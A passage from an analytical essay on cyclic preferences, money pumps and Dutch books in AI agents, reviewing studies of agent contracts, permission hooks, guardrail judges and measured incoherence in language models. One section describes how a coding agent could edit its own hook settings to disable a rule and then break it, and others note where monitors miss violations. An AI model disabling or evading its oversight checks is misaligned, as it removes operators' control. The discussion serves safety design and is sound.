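Recovery suits mistakes that the agent can undo. The agent can rewrite a rude draft, but it may not be able to get out of a contract it has signed. The hosting company should therefore use software to prevent the agent from replacing A.

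### Limits on what an agent can spend

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) limit the resources an agent may use instead of how it behaves. They cite a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. Each contract sets a budget for each resource, such as tokens, tool calls, money or time, and ends when the agent exhausts any one of them. An agent can delegate work to other agents under their own contracts, but it cannot give them more than its own budget allows.

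Ye and Tan end the contract instead of penalising the agent because developers usually create such an agent for one task and then discard it, so it has no future in which to be penalised. A penalty would therefore work only if the agent's selection rule already counted it as a disadvantage.

A budget limits the damage from a money pump without identifying the bad trades. If the company allows the hosting agent $5 in fees, the broker can run the standard pump five times instead of indefinitely. But the limit could also prevent the agent from paying a worthwhile fee later.

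### Hooks and permission rules

Developers can also add individual checks without adopting a framework. A permission rule allows or forbids a type of action outright. For example, Ye and Tan's contracts include a list of permitted skills, so an agent assigned to analyse data cannot use a payment tool even if one is available. Hooks like those in Claude Code can instead allow or block actions case by case.

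Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish refusing an action before it runs from letting it run and withholding the result. Only the first can prevent an irreversible action. A hook that examines the broker's confirmation after the agent has accepted C can hide the confirmation from the model, but the company still has the new contract.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the check itself fails, for instance because the rules file is unavailable. A fail-closed check blocks the action, while a fail-open check lets it through. For the hosting agent, a fail-open lock would leave the company exposed to the broker whenever the check crashed, but a fail-closed lock would sometimes block harmless actions.

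Hooks that let a language model decide help with rules that are hard to formalise, but that model may share the agent's weaknesses. In He and colleagues' experiments, NeMo Guardrails used the same model as both agent and judge, and conformance ranged from 60% to 91%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues studied shared failures by having one agent hand its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. When the second agent used a model from a different company, the figure was still 79%. Much of the overlap may therefore come from hard tasks or from errors the first agent passes on. Changing the judge's model may help, but it does not make the judge independent of the agent.

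### Who controls the commitment

These designs differ in who writes the commitment, who can revise it, what the software checks, and what happens after a violation.

| Design | Writer | Who can revise it | What it checks | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA | People approve the rules, the model writes the plan | The operator (rules), the model (plan) | Every tool call | The model gets a reason and the remaining steps |
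| Agent Behavioral Contracts | The contract's author, before deployment | Whoever controls the contract file | Outputs and actions at each turn | A retry, then possibly a human or the end of the session |
| Agent Contracts | The operator or a delegating agent | Nobody, once the contract is active | Resources and time used | The contract ends |
| Hook | The developer | Anyone who can edit the settings | Tool calls the developer selects | The model gets a reason |

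Who can revise the rules matters most when an agent may try to escape its commitment. A coding agent can often edit files, and if these include the settings for its own hooks, it can disable the hook that enforces a rule and then break the rule. The operator therefore needs to keep the rules where the agent cannot change them. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that the agent's owner defines and signs cryptographically. Each version of the rules is fixed, so any change requires a new version.

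This gives the owner the role of Odysseus's crew, except that Odysseus asked to be restrained and the agent may not have. The owner can also release the agent when circumstances change, for instance if the company needs B's reliability after all.

Software can also miss violations because it doesn't check everything an agent does. SOTERIA's monitor checks tool calls, so it would not catch an agent that falsely promises a customer a refund in an ordinary message. Agent Behavioral Contracts can cover such messages, but in Bhardwaj's experiments a language model had to judge them.

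### Obeying the rules with cyclic preferences

A strong enough guarantee works whatever the agent prefers. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), software admits an agent's tool calls only if they will keep a contract, and the agent can submit proofs to support its requests. The main theorem is that, under four assumptions, the contract holds throughout its life whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. One assumption covers every state the system can reach, including through outside events. The guarantee doesn't require coherent preferences, so the contract would hold even if the agent chose its calls at random.

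An agent can therefore conform fully and still lose money in a pump. Suppose the hosting agent must read a contract's terms before signing, pay no more than $35, and confirm the result afterwards. It could write a plan to replace A with C, C with B, and B with A-minus, taking all three precautions each time. The verifier would approve this plan, the monitor would allow every call, and the company would lose its dollar as before.

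The company could have the software enforce a version of Thornley's rule, which would forbid any contract that is worse on at least one criterion, and better on none, than a contract the agent gave up earlier. SOTERIA's formulas can compare a proposed call with past ones, so they could express this rule if the record included each contract's terms. The verifier would then reject the plan. If the agent made the first two trades anyway, the monitor would block the third, because A-minus is worse than A. The company would avoid paying $11 for A, but it would be left with B for $20, and the agent would still prefer A-minus.

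## Incoherence measured in language models, and what a partial check misses

The hosting agent's cyclic preferences come from an explicit selection rule. Language models have no such rule, so researchers look for cycles by asking the models to choose between many pairs of options.

### Cycles in models' choices

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports an early test in which ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 chose between gambles, 60,000 times in all. The test found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 instances, all from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions.

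Models' moral choices look less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model completed 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders. Each set compared violations of seven principles. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, even when a model needed to favour the higher-ranked violation in each pair just half the time or more. At a 90% threshold, eight did. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases.

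Averaging hid most of this incoherence. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, and these rankings were almost the same. But the averaged rankings did not match those from any individual set. A company that tests its agent only on averages could therefore conclude that the agent is coherent and miss the incoherence that a broker could encounter when dealing with it one choice at a time.

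Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether cycles are just random errors around one ranking. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, one ranking with random noise could not explain the choices. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent on its own, often predicted them better. But mixtures are probably not the whole explanation, since only 13 of the 60 sets in the moral study could have come from any mixture of consistent rankings.

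If a model switches between rankings, its losses depend on how often it switches. Suppose the hosting agent is equally likely to rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, from best to worst, and a $1 fee never changes its choice. It then prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. If it draws a new ranking at every offer, it completes the standard pump with probability (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30%. If it keeps one ranking throughout, it never completes the pump, because no single ranking favours all three trades. These studies do not show which happens, since they tested separate choices rather than sequences of trades.

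### Choices that shift with the menu

Models can rank options consistently and still choose differently depending on how a menu presents them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Eleven models also passed at least 95% of the transitivity tests, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 86%.

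The models did much worse when the two options were the same portfolio. An unbiased model would choose each position half the time, but seven of the 12 put, on average, more than 99% of the probability on one of the two.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the models' choices. It should have left the relative odds of the original two unchanged. Buchanan and Foster scored this with the index

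2 / (1 + *e*<sup>|*D*|</sup>),

where *D* is the change in the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 would mean a factor of about 1.2.

Such shifts matter most when a model is nearly indifferent. A broker might switch an agent's choice from A to B by adding a useless fourth contract, but would have more trouble reversing a strong preference. The high transitivity scores may overstate how consistent an agent would be in practice. Buchanan and Foster showed the models each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before scoring, but an agent reading a broker's list sees only one order. The models also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

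### Bets against a model's forecasts

An agent's probabilities can contradict each other, just as its preferences can. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at a price the agent considers fair, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose the hosting agent gives a 60% chance that contract B will become cheaper next month and a 50% chance that it won't. It should regard $0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if B becomes cheaper, and $0.50 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back $1 either way.

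In a Dutch book, as in a money pump, the agent accepts deals that each look reasonable and loses overall. A Dutch book exploits the agent's probabilities, while a money pump on cyclic preferences works even when the agent is certain what every trade will bring. An agent can have coherent forecasts and cyclic preferences, or the reverse. A money pump also needs a series of choices, whereas a bettor can offer all the bets in a Dutch book at once, so the agent can lose to a Dutch book without ever abandoning a plan.

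Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure incoherence by treating a model's forecasts as prices and calculating the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

They gave 15 models a stock's returns for the past 60 days. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that combine these ranges, excluding the impossible and certain events. Each question went to a separate session, as if it came from a different user. The sample covered 100 stock-date pairs.

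If the model gives event *i* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and the bettor stakes *b*<sub>*i*</sub> on it, the guaranteed profit is

*L* = max<sub>*b*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>), where Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*b*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ 1.

Here *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The total stake is at most one unit, so *L* is the profit per unit staked.

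In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to either. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 lower. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each narrow range, and a third against the combined one, makes a third of that gap, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

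Average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

Andrews and Sarkar tested several prompt changes on GPT-OSS-120B. Asking all 14 questions together reduced the profit to about the level rounding would produce. Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. This model's incoherence is therefore mostly systematic, and repeating a question would not reveal it.

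Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Instructing it to count these frequencies itself and then adjust them using its judgement made its forecasts much less coherent, so a written procedure can increase inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made the forecasts less coherent.

Asking related questions together works only if someone knows which questions are related. A company's staff may ask its agent about prices on Monday and outages on Thursday without noticing that the answers constrain each other. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to consider related events even when a prompt mentions only one of them, but they did not test this.

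### The distance to coherence

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, restates a known result that Andrews and Sarkar also prove. The largest guaranteed loss per unit staked equals the distance from the agent's forecasts to the nearest coherent set. Distance here means the largest difference on any single statement:

*L* = min<sub>*μ*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> |*μ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

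where *μ* ranges over the coherent sets of forecasts.

In the proof, the bettor first chooses bets, and an opponent then chooses the worst outcome for those bets. The result is the same if the opponent chooses a probability distribution over outcomes, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. Each distribution corresponds to a coherent set of forecasts. By a minimax theorem, the result is also the same if the opponent moves first. The bettor then does best by betting the whole unit on the statement where the agent's forecast differs most from the opponent's coherent set, and the expected profit equals that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent set that makes the largest difference as small as possible.

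In the stock example, raising the first two forecasts by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent. The result for Mistral Small 3.2 means that, on average, at least one forecast in a set would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

### Three questions, checked two at a time

A program that checks every forecast together may face an enormous calculation, because each new statement can double the number of possible combinations of true and false. Dragonevskiy therefore considers bettors who can use at most *k* logically related statements at a time. If *L*<sub>*k*</sub> is the largest loss that such a bettor can guarantee, then

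*L*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>3</sub> ≤ … ≤ *L*,

because a bettor who may use more statements can still use fewer. For a fixed *k*, the work grows at a manageable rate as the number of statements increases. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A hundred statements contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but may have up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of true and false.

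A small example shows what a limited check can miss. Suppose the company asks its agent whether each of three providers, A, B and C, will have an outage next month. The agent gives a probability of 0.9 that exactly one of A and B will have an outage, and the same probability for B and C and for A and C.

| Outages next month | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| All three providers or none | 0 |
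| One or two providers | 2 |

Each answer is yes or no, so at least two of the three providers must give the same answer, and at most two pairs can differ. Suppose the agent buys one bet on each pair at its own prices, and each bet pays $1 if that pair differs. The three bets cost $2.70 and return at most $2, so the agent loses at least $0.70, or about 0.233 per unit staked. The nearest coherent forecasts give each pair a probability of two-thirds, which is about 0.233 below 0.9, as the distance result requires.

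A program that checks the forecasts two at a time would find no conflict. For example, A and B can differ 90% of the time while B and C also differ 90% of the time, because both pairs could differ 80% of the time, only the first pair 10% of the time, and only the second pair 10% of the time. The same is true of any other two forecasts, so the program would find the conflict only if it checked all three together.

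Checking three or even four forecasts at a time can also miss incoherence. Suppose five providers in a ring each answer yes or no, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to each neighbouring pair giving different answers. The answer must change an even number of times around the ring to return to where it started, so at most four pairs can differ. At the agent's probabilities, five bets that each pay $1 if a pair differs cost $4.50 and return at most $4, yet any four of the forecasts are compatible. Larger rings, with probabilities closer to 1, can produce incoherent forecasts that pass a check on any fixed number at a time.

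Cyclic preferences are easier to detect. As with the outage forecasts, any two of the hosting agent's preferences among A, B and C are compatible. But transitivity is a condition on three options at a time, so a program that has the agent's ranking of every pair can find any violation by checking every group of three.

### Training against pairs of forecasts

Dragonevskiy also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to avoid Dutch books that use two forecasts, either for a statement and its negation or for the same statement in two question formats. The main experiment also rewarded accurate answers to factual questions. On new statements and their negations, the median loss was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained only on the factual task. The accuracy reward could account for part of this reduction, since it lowered the loss to 0.118 without the betting penalty.

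The training had mixed effects on patterns that involve three statements. In one such pattern, if mountain A is higher than B, and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average loss on this pattern fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, even though the training never included it. In an earlier experiment, however, losses on statements joined by "and" did not clearly improve.

The earlier experiment did not add a reward for accurate probabilities, and half of its runs produced a coherent but useless model. Some of these models answered 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. All these results come from small models, and the paper has had no outside peer review.

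### When actions do not follow beliefs

Even coherent forecasts help only if an agent acts on them. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its situation, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, given these beliefs, between the best action and the action the model took. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

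These averages are hard to interpret because the estimates were rough. The estimated values predicted only 29% of actions in new situations before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four directions. Three cases give clearer evidence. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still tried to move through it, so a program that checked only the model's reports would have found nothing wrong.

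### Pumps outside a scaffold's checks

A scaffold's rules protect an agent only against the patterns they cover. The enforced version of Thornley's rule, for example, stops the standard pump but not the upfront pump.

The rule compares each offer only with contracts the agent has given up. The agent has not given up any when the broker first asks for $1 to let the company keep A, so the software allows the payment. The rule would also allow B at the second offer and C at the third. A sophisticated agent still expects to end up with B if it refuses to pay, so it pays the dollar. If the company extended the rule to compare each offer with the current contract as well, the software would block the payment, but the agent would accept B at the next offer and leave the company with a $20 contract.

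A broker may also get a bad offer past a check by describing it differently. If he offers A for 12 instalments of $0.92, the total is $11.04, but software that checks only the price field would compare $0.92 with the original $10 and approve the trade. Similarly, a $1 limit on each fee does not limit the total if the agent can pay repeatedly, although a budget for the whole task would.

### An experiment with pumps inside and outside the checks

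An experiment could test whether written commitments protect the same model as well as enforced ones do. The researchers would have the model choose between many pairs of contracts, with each pair shown in both orders and in several wordings. They would keep groups of three contracts that repeatedly produced a cycle, and retest them in new sessions to exclude cycles that arose by chance. They could then build money pumps around the cycles that remained.

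The model would face each pump under three conditions, in random order and with all offers announced in advance.

| Condition | What the model reads | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The company's request and the offers | Runs every valid request |
| Written plan | The same text, plus a plan never to take a contract worse than one given up earlier | Runs every valid request |
| Enforcement | The same text as in the bare condition, plus the reason for any block | Blocks contracts that break the same rule |

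The check would cover the standard pump, but not the upfront pump or a version of the standard pump with the final fee hidden in instalments. Both uncovered pumps are needed because only a model that looks ahead would pay the upfront pump's fee, while a myopic model would refuse to pay for A but might still accept the instalments. A fourth sequence would contain a genuinely better offer, to measure how often each commitment made the model miss one. Some runs should also include an irrelevant note as long as the written plan, since extra text alone can change a model's choices.

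The researchers would record any fee the model could have avoided and the contract it ended with. They would then remove the plan and the software and repeat the original comparisons in new sessions. If enforcement only blocks particular trades, it should prevent losses in the standard pump, leave losses in the other two about as high as in the bare condition, and leave the cycles intact. A written plan might be less reliable than enforcement in the standard pump but work better against the instalments, because the model could add up the payments and recognise a worse deal.

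The experiment would need many runs to detect moderate effects. With 200 independent runs per condition, if the share of runs with an avoidable loss fell from 30% to 20%, the difference would be just over two standard errors.

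## Consistent agent or constrained chooser

Such an experiment would show whether a model's cycles persist when software stops it from losing money, but people could still disagree about how to describe the result. Suppose the hosting agent takes a free lock on A at the start of the upfront pump, so the company keeps its contract for $10. One could say that the agent is as incoherent as before and the lock only restrains it. One could also say that it now behaves consistently, and that preferences are just patterns in behaviour. Or one could count the lock as part of the agent, so that the model's coherence alone no longer determines whether the agent is coherent. These descriptions rest on different views of what a preference is and where an agent ends.

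### A ranking that the lock hides

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition. Someone who prefers X to Y would rank X above Y if they compared the two, whether or not they could choose between them. On this account, the locked agent still prefers C to A, because it would rank C above A if the company asked. The lock stops the agent from acting on that preference but doesn't remove it, just as foam around a glass keeps the glass from breaking but leaves it as fragile as before.

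If coherence is a property of an agent's mental states, a lock cannot make the agent coherent, however many losses it prevents, because it leaves the agent's cyclic preferences in place. Replacing them with acyclic preferences would make the agent coherent, but Gustafsson counts that kind of escape as a victory for the money-pump argument.

The mental reading is harder to apply to a language model whose choices depend on the order of the options or on a note in its context. Such a model may have a separate disposition for each way of presenting a pair of contracts, rather than one settled disposition about the pair. The hosting agent is an easier case because its rule is explicit and the lock does not affect its comparisons.

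### Acting as if tastes were stable

On the behavioural reading, a system's preferences are a summary of what it does. *Why Not Subagents?* describes coherence theorems in terms of behaviour, as showing that a system either acts in a way that maximises some utility function or throws away resources. If the locked agent never wastes the company's money, there is nothing wrong with it on this reading.

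Economists have studied a similar question about consumers whose tastes change. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call a consumer's choices effectively consistent if naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same unique purchases at every combination of prices and income, and a single unchanging utility function could produce all of those purchases.

In their simplest case, utility is logarithmic. Suppose a consumer has 120 to spend over three periods, and a unit of consumption always costs 1. If she consumes *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub> in the three periods, she ranks plans in period one by

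ln *c*<sub>1</sub> + ½ ln *c*<sub>2</sub> + ½ ln *c*<sub>3</sub>,

and in period two by

ln *c*<sub>2</sub> + ½ ln *c*<sub>3</sub>.

This is the present bias described earlier, with *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan in period one | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| What a naive consumer does | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| What a sophisticated consumer does | 60 | 40 | 20 |

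With logarithmic utility, the consumer divides her budget in proportion to the weights. In period one she therefore spends 60 and plans to split the rest equally. In period two she gives the present twice the weight of the future, so she spends 40 and leaves 20.

A sophisticated consumer foresees this split, but it does not change how much she spends first. If she leaves an amount *R*, she expects to consume two-thirds of it in period two and one-third in period three. In period one she values this at

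½ ln(2*R*/3) + ½ ln(*R*/3) = ln *R* + a constant.

The constant does not affect her choice, so she maximises ln *c*<sub>1</sub> + ln(120 − *c*<sub>1</sub>) and spends 60.

Someone with the unchanging utility function

ln *c*<sub>1</sub> + ⅔ ln *c*<sub>2</sub> + ⅓ ln *c*<sub>3</sub>

would also consume 60, 40 and 20. This person would spend half of any budget on period one, a third on period two and a sixth on period three, whatever the prices. So would the consumer with changing tastes, which makes her choices effectively consistent.

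Selden and Wei show that this can happen without logarithms. It is enough for the utility functions in the two periods to have the form

*U*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*g*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)*c*<sub>2</sub>, *g*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)*c*<sub>3</sub>) and *U*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*g*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)*c*<sub>2</sub>, *g*(*c*<sub>1</sub>)*c*<sub>3</sub>),

where *g* is positive and all three functions are increasing, smooth and suitably curved. First-period spending then doesn't depend on later prices, and *U*<sub>2</sub>, applied to all three periods, is the stable utility function. In the example, *g*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) is just *c*<sub>1</sub>. Another sufficient condition has third-period consumption enter both utility functions as a simple added term. Selden and Wei leave open whether there are other cases.

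Many common utility functions fail the test. If square roots replace the logarithms in the example, the naive consumer ends up with 80, 32 and 8, and the sophisticated one with about 82.8, 29.8 and 7.4. The sophisticated consumer spends more at first because she expects to divide the remainder later in a way she now dislikes. Selden and Wei's results imply that no stable utility function can account for these choices across all prices and incomes.

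### What the stable function leaves out

Even when a stable function exists, it can fail to match the consumer's preferences. In period one, she would rather have 30 units in each later period than 40 and then 20, but the stable function ranks 40 and then 20 higher.

Selden and Wei acknowledge that one generally cannot tell from purchase data whether someone has changing tastes or maximises the stable function. Bond trades can sometimes help distinguish the two. In the example, a naive consumer buys 30 bonds that mature in period two and 30 that mature in period three, then sells ten of the longer ones. A consumer with stable tastes buys 40 and 20 from the start. A sophisticated consumer with changing tastes also buys 40 and 20, so her bond trades do not distinguish her from the consumer with stable tastes.

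Offering a commitment device would distinguish the two consumers. In period one, the sophisticated consumer would give up to 3⅓ units of period-three consumption to guarantee 30 units in each later period, instead of the 40 and 20 she expects. A consumer with the stable utility function would give up nothing, because she already prefers 40 and 20. The behavioural reading therefore depends on which behaviour one observes.

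Effective consistency also protects a consumer from money pumps only in certain settings. Selden and Wei describe certain kinds of preferences and show that, if all consumers have them and prices are known and fixed, a market equilibrium exists in which nobody suffers a sure loss. But they note that a consumer with such preferences is still vulnerable to a carefully chosen series of trades.

For example, suppose the consumer owns the right to 60, 30 and 30 units in periods one, two and three, and can trade with only one person. He announces that in period two he will offer her ten extra units for ten fewer in period three. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will accept and end with 40 and 20. He then promises not to make that offer if she gives up one unit of period-three consumption now. She prefers 30 and 29 to 40 and 20, so she gives up the unit, although she could have kept 30 and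 30 by refusing both offers. In an open market she would have no reason to accept his deal, because someone else would offer her the same exchange in period two.

### The trees a lock covers

A locked system can meet a similar condition: a single stable ranking would produce its choices in every decision tree in a specified set. If the company starts with A and every offer is to replace A with something else, the lock makes the company keep A. Any utility function that ranks A first would produce the same choice.

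A utility function that fits the locked agent's choices is less informative than one that fits the consumer's. The consumer responds to prices, and her stable utility function predicts how. The lock keeps the agent on A whatever B and C cost, so even an agent that chose at random would look consistent under it. To account for the choices made under the lock, a utility function would have to rank A first even if B became free.

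The system may fail to meet the condition outside the trees the lock covers. Suppose the company asks the agent to choose hosting for a second website. The agent's preferences are still cyclic, so no utility function can represent its choices there. If the company buys A for the new site, the broker can run the upfront pump on that contract and collect his dollar. The agent's behaviour is therefore consistent only for the choices the lock covers, and a claim about the system in general needs evidence from a much wider set.

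### Where the agent ends

So far, the agent has been either the model or the model with its lock. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that some things outside a person's head can be part of their mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, much as someone else would remember it. They hold that the notebook plays the role of Otto's memory, and that beliefs can consist partly of things in the environment.

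"The Extended Mind", by Clark and Chalmers, argues that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it. A person and an external object can form a coupled system, in which both help to control behaviour. Removing the object makes the system less capable, just as removing part of the brain would. On this view, the hosting agent's external state could be part of the agent even though the agent chooses badly without it.

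One objection is that people can lose notebooks, so real thinking must happen in the part of the system that is always there. Clark and Chalmers reply that reliable coupling is what matters. People also temporarily lose some of their mental abilities when they sleep or get drunk, yet those abilities are still theirs. A file that the scaffold loads at every step could be coupled reliably enough, while one that the agent only sometimes opens might not be.

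In a passage quoted by *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Clark and Chalmers also mention four features of Otto's notebook that help make its contents his beliefs. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds. The information is also there because he accepted it at some earlier time.

The hosting agent's log of refused options fits this description fairly well if the agent writes the entries, reads them before each choice and acts on them. A note that the company writes is less like Otto's notebook, since the agent may never have accepted it. A lock that works outside the agent's context fits worst, because it gives the agent no information to accept and only stops an action the agent has already chosen.

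Some of these features may not be necessary. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, an ordinary person who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, though they are always right. The names presumably come from his own memory. If so, a log could also remain part of an agent that doubts one of its entries.

### The extended will

Self-control may also extend beyond the head. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson (2009) argue that experiments on irrational choice may show how much human rationality depends on "scaffolding" in the environment. People use pen and paper for long multiplication because they cannot keep the intermediate results in mind. Similarly, a self-controlled person may be someone who arranges their life to need little willpower. On this view, a saver with a locked account has more self-control than a test of willpower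 alone would suggest.

Thaler and Shefrin (1981) model a person as a farsighted planner and a myopic doer in conflict with each other. They compare this conflict to the one between a firm's owners and managers, and point out that people and firms use the same techniques to limit the damage. Shefrin (2025) calls this the first formal two-system economic model of individual decisions.

The model fits the saver better than the hosting agent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the self-control problems Thaler studied as stopping people from carrying out their best plans, even when they can work those plans out. The hosting agent cannot work out a best plan because its preferences form a cycle. It has something like a doer but no planner. The company can plan for it by deciding to keep A, and together they then closely resemble the firm in Thaler and Shefrin's comparison. A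 firm can follow a consistent policy even if its managers would prefer another, but the policy belongs to the owners.

### A rule from someone else

The main objection to counting the lock as part of the agent is that a rule imposed by someone else isn't the agent's own. A prisoner who cannot get to a casino is not keeping a resolution to stop gambling, even if he gambles no more than someone who made one. Otto accepted what is in his notebook, but the company can install a lock that the agent never accepted and would remove if it could.

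One reply is that people don't choose all of their scaffolding. Heath and Anderson explicitly include support that is public and perhaps even unchosen. For instance, an employer's deadline can help someone finish a report they would otherwise put off. It would be odd to deny that this person carried out their plan just because someone else set the deadline.

But the deadline supports something the person already wants. Heath and Anderson define procrastination as delaying an unpleasant task despite knowing that delay will make it worse and having reason to expect regret. They take the regret to suggest that the person in some sense wanted to do the task all along. The hosting agent gives no comparable sign, because it ranks C above A and so would have no reason to regret taking C instead.

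This suggests that an unchosen rule can belong to an agent's extended will if it helps the agent do what it already has reason to want. The free lock in the upfront pump is a borderline case. The agent chose the lock over A-minus and B, and it gave the agent the best outcome it could expect. But the lock also rules out C, which the agent prefers to A, so the agent accepted the lock as a way out of this series of offers, without judging A the best contract. If the company installs the same lock without asking, the agent hasn't accepted it even in that limited sense.

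### Four separate questions

The disagreement becomes easier to handle once one separates four questions that people tend to run together.

| Question | What to examine | Hosting agent with a free lock on A |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model coherent? | Its comparisons, without the lock | No |
| Is the system's behaviour consistent? | Its choices across a stated set of trees | Yes where the lock applies, not in general |
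| Can someone exploit the system? | Avoidable losses in series of offers it knows in advance | Not by replacing A, but possibly through other contracts |
| Whose plan does the system keep? | Who chose the rule and who can change it | The company's, if it installed the lock; the agent has no best plan |

A coherent model can be part of an inconsistent system. For example, the model may always choose the contract with the highest score, while the scaffold sometimes leaves a setup fee out of the offer it passes to the model. The system could then choose contract A on Monday and contract B on Friday, even though the terms and the model's way of ranking them stayed the same.

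Inconsistent behaviour doesn't always lead to exploitation. An agent may abandon its plan for no new reason, but a broker cannot charge it for changing its mind if the software blocks all such fees. And a system that behaves consistently and never loses money may still be carrying out a plan that only its operator wants.

Gustafsson's argument concerns the model's coherence. A company that lets an agent spend its money cares more about whether the agent can be exploited, but it still has reason to ask about coherence, because a preference cycle hidden by the lock can cause losses wherever the lock does not apply.

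### Three ways to probe the system

Three tests would help to separate the mental reading, the behavioural reading and the view that the agent extends to its scaffold.

| Test | Mental reading | Behavioural reading | Extended view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the lock | A return to C is evidence that the cycle was there all along | The result describes a different system | The agent may have lost a working part |
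| Offer a trade the lock does not cover | The cycle may reappear | A new cycle limits the claim of consistency | The lock may be too narrow to count as part of a general ability |
| Let the agent rewrite its commitment | The change is evidence of how it ranks the alternatives | The consistency may not last | Keeping the rule is some evidence that it is the agent's own |

Removing the lock tests what the agent would do by itself, but the result needs careful interpretation. Otto would fail to find the museum without his notebook, yet Clark and Chalmers would not conclude that he never knew the address. It would be more surprising if the agent still kept A after the lock was gone. Heath and Anderson describe merchants who have used an abacus for so long that they have absorbed the scaffolding and can calculate without it, sometimes while moving their fingers slightly. A language model whose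 parameters stay fixed cannot absorb a lock like this, although its developers could train it on records of the locked system's choices. The model might also keep A because those records are still in its context, so the test should start in a new session.

A trade that the lock does not cover is a harder test for the behavioural reading. The second website, for example, involves the same contracts and preferences but has no lock. If the agent chose consistently there too, the lock alone could not explain its consistency. If it went round the cycle, the company could extend the lock to all hosting contracts, or have the software score every contract and buy the best. With the scoring software, the system would choose contracts consistently, but the model would no longer be making the choice.

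The most direct test of whose plan the system keeps is to let the agent rewrite its commitment. The present-biased saver would leave a savings lock in place on day 0 and remove it on day 1, which would show that the lock enforces the earlier ranking. A myopic hosting agent would keep swapping locks, as it did when the seller offered locks on all three contracts, so none would count as its own plan.

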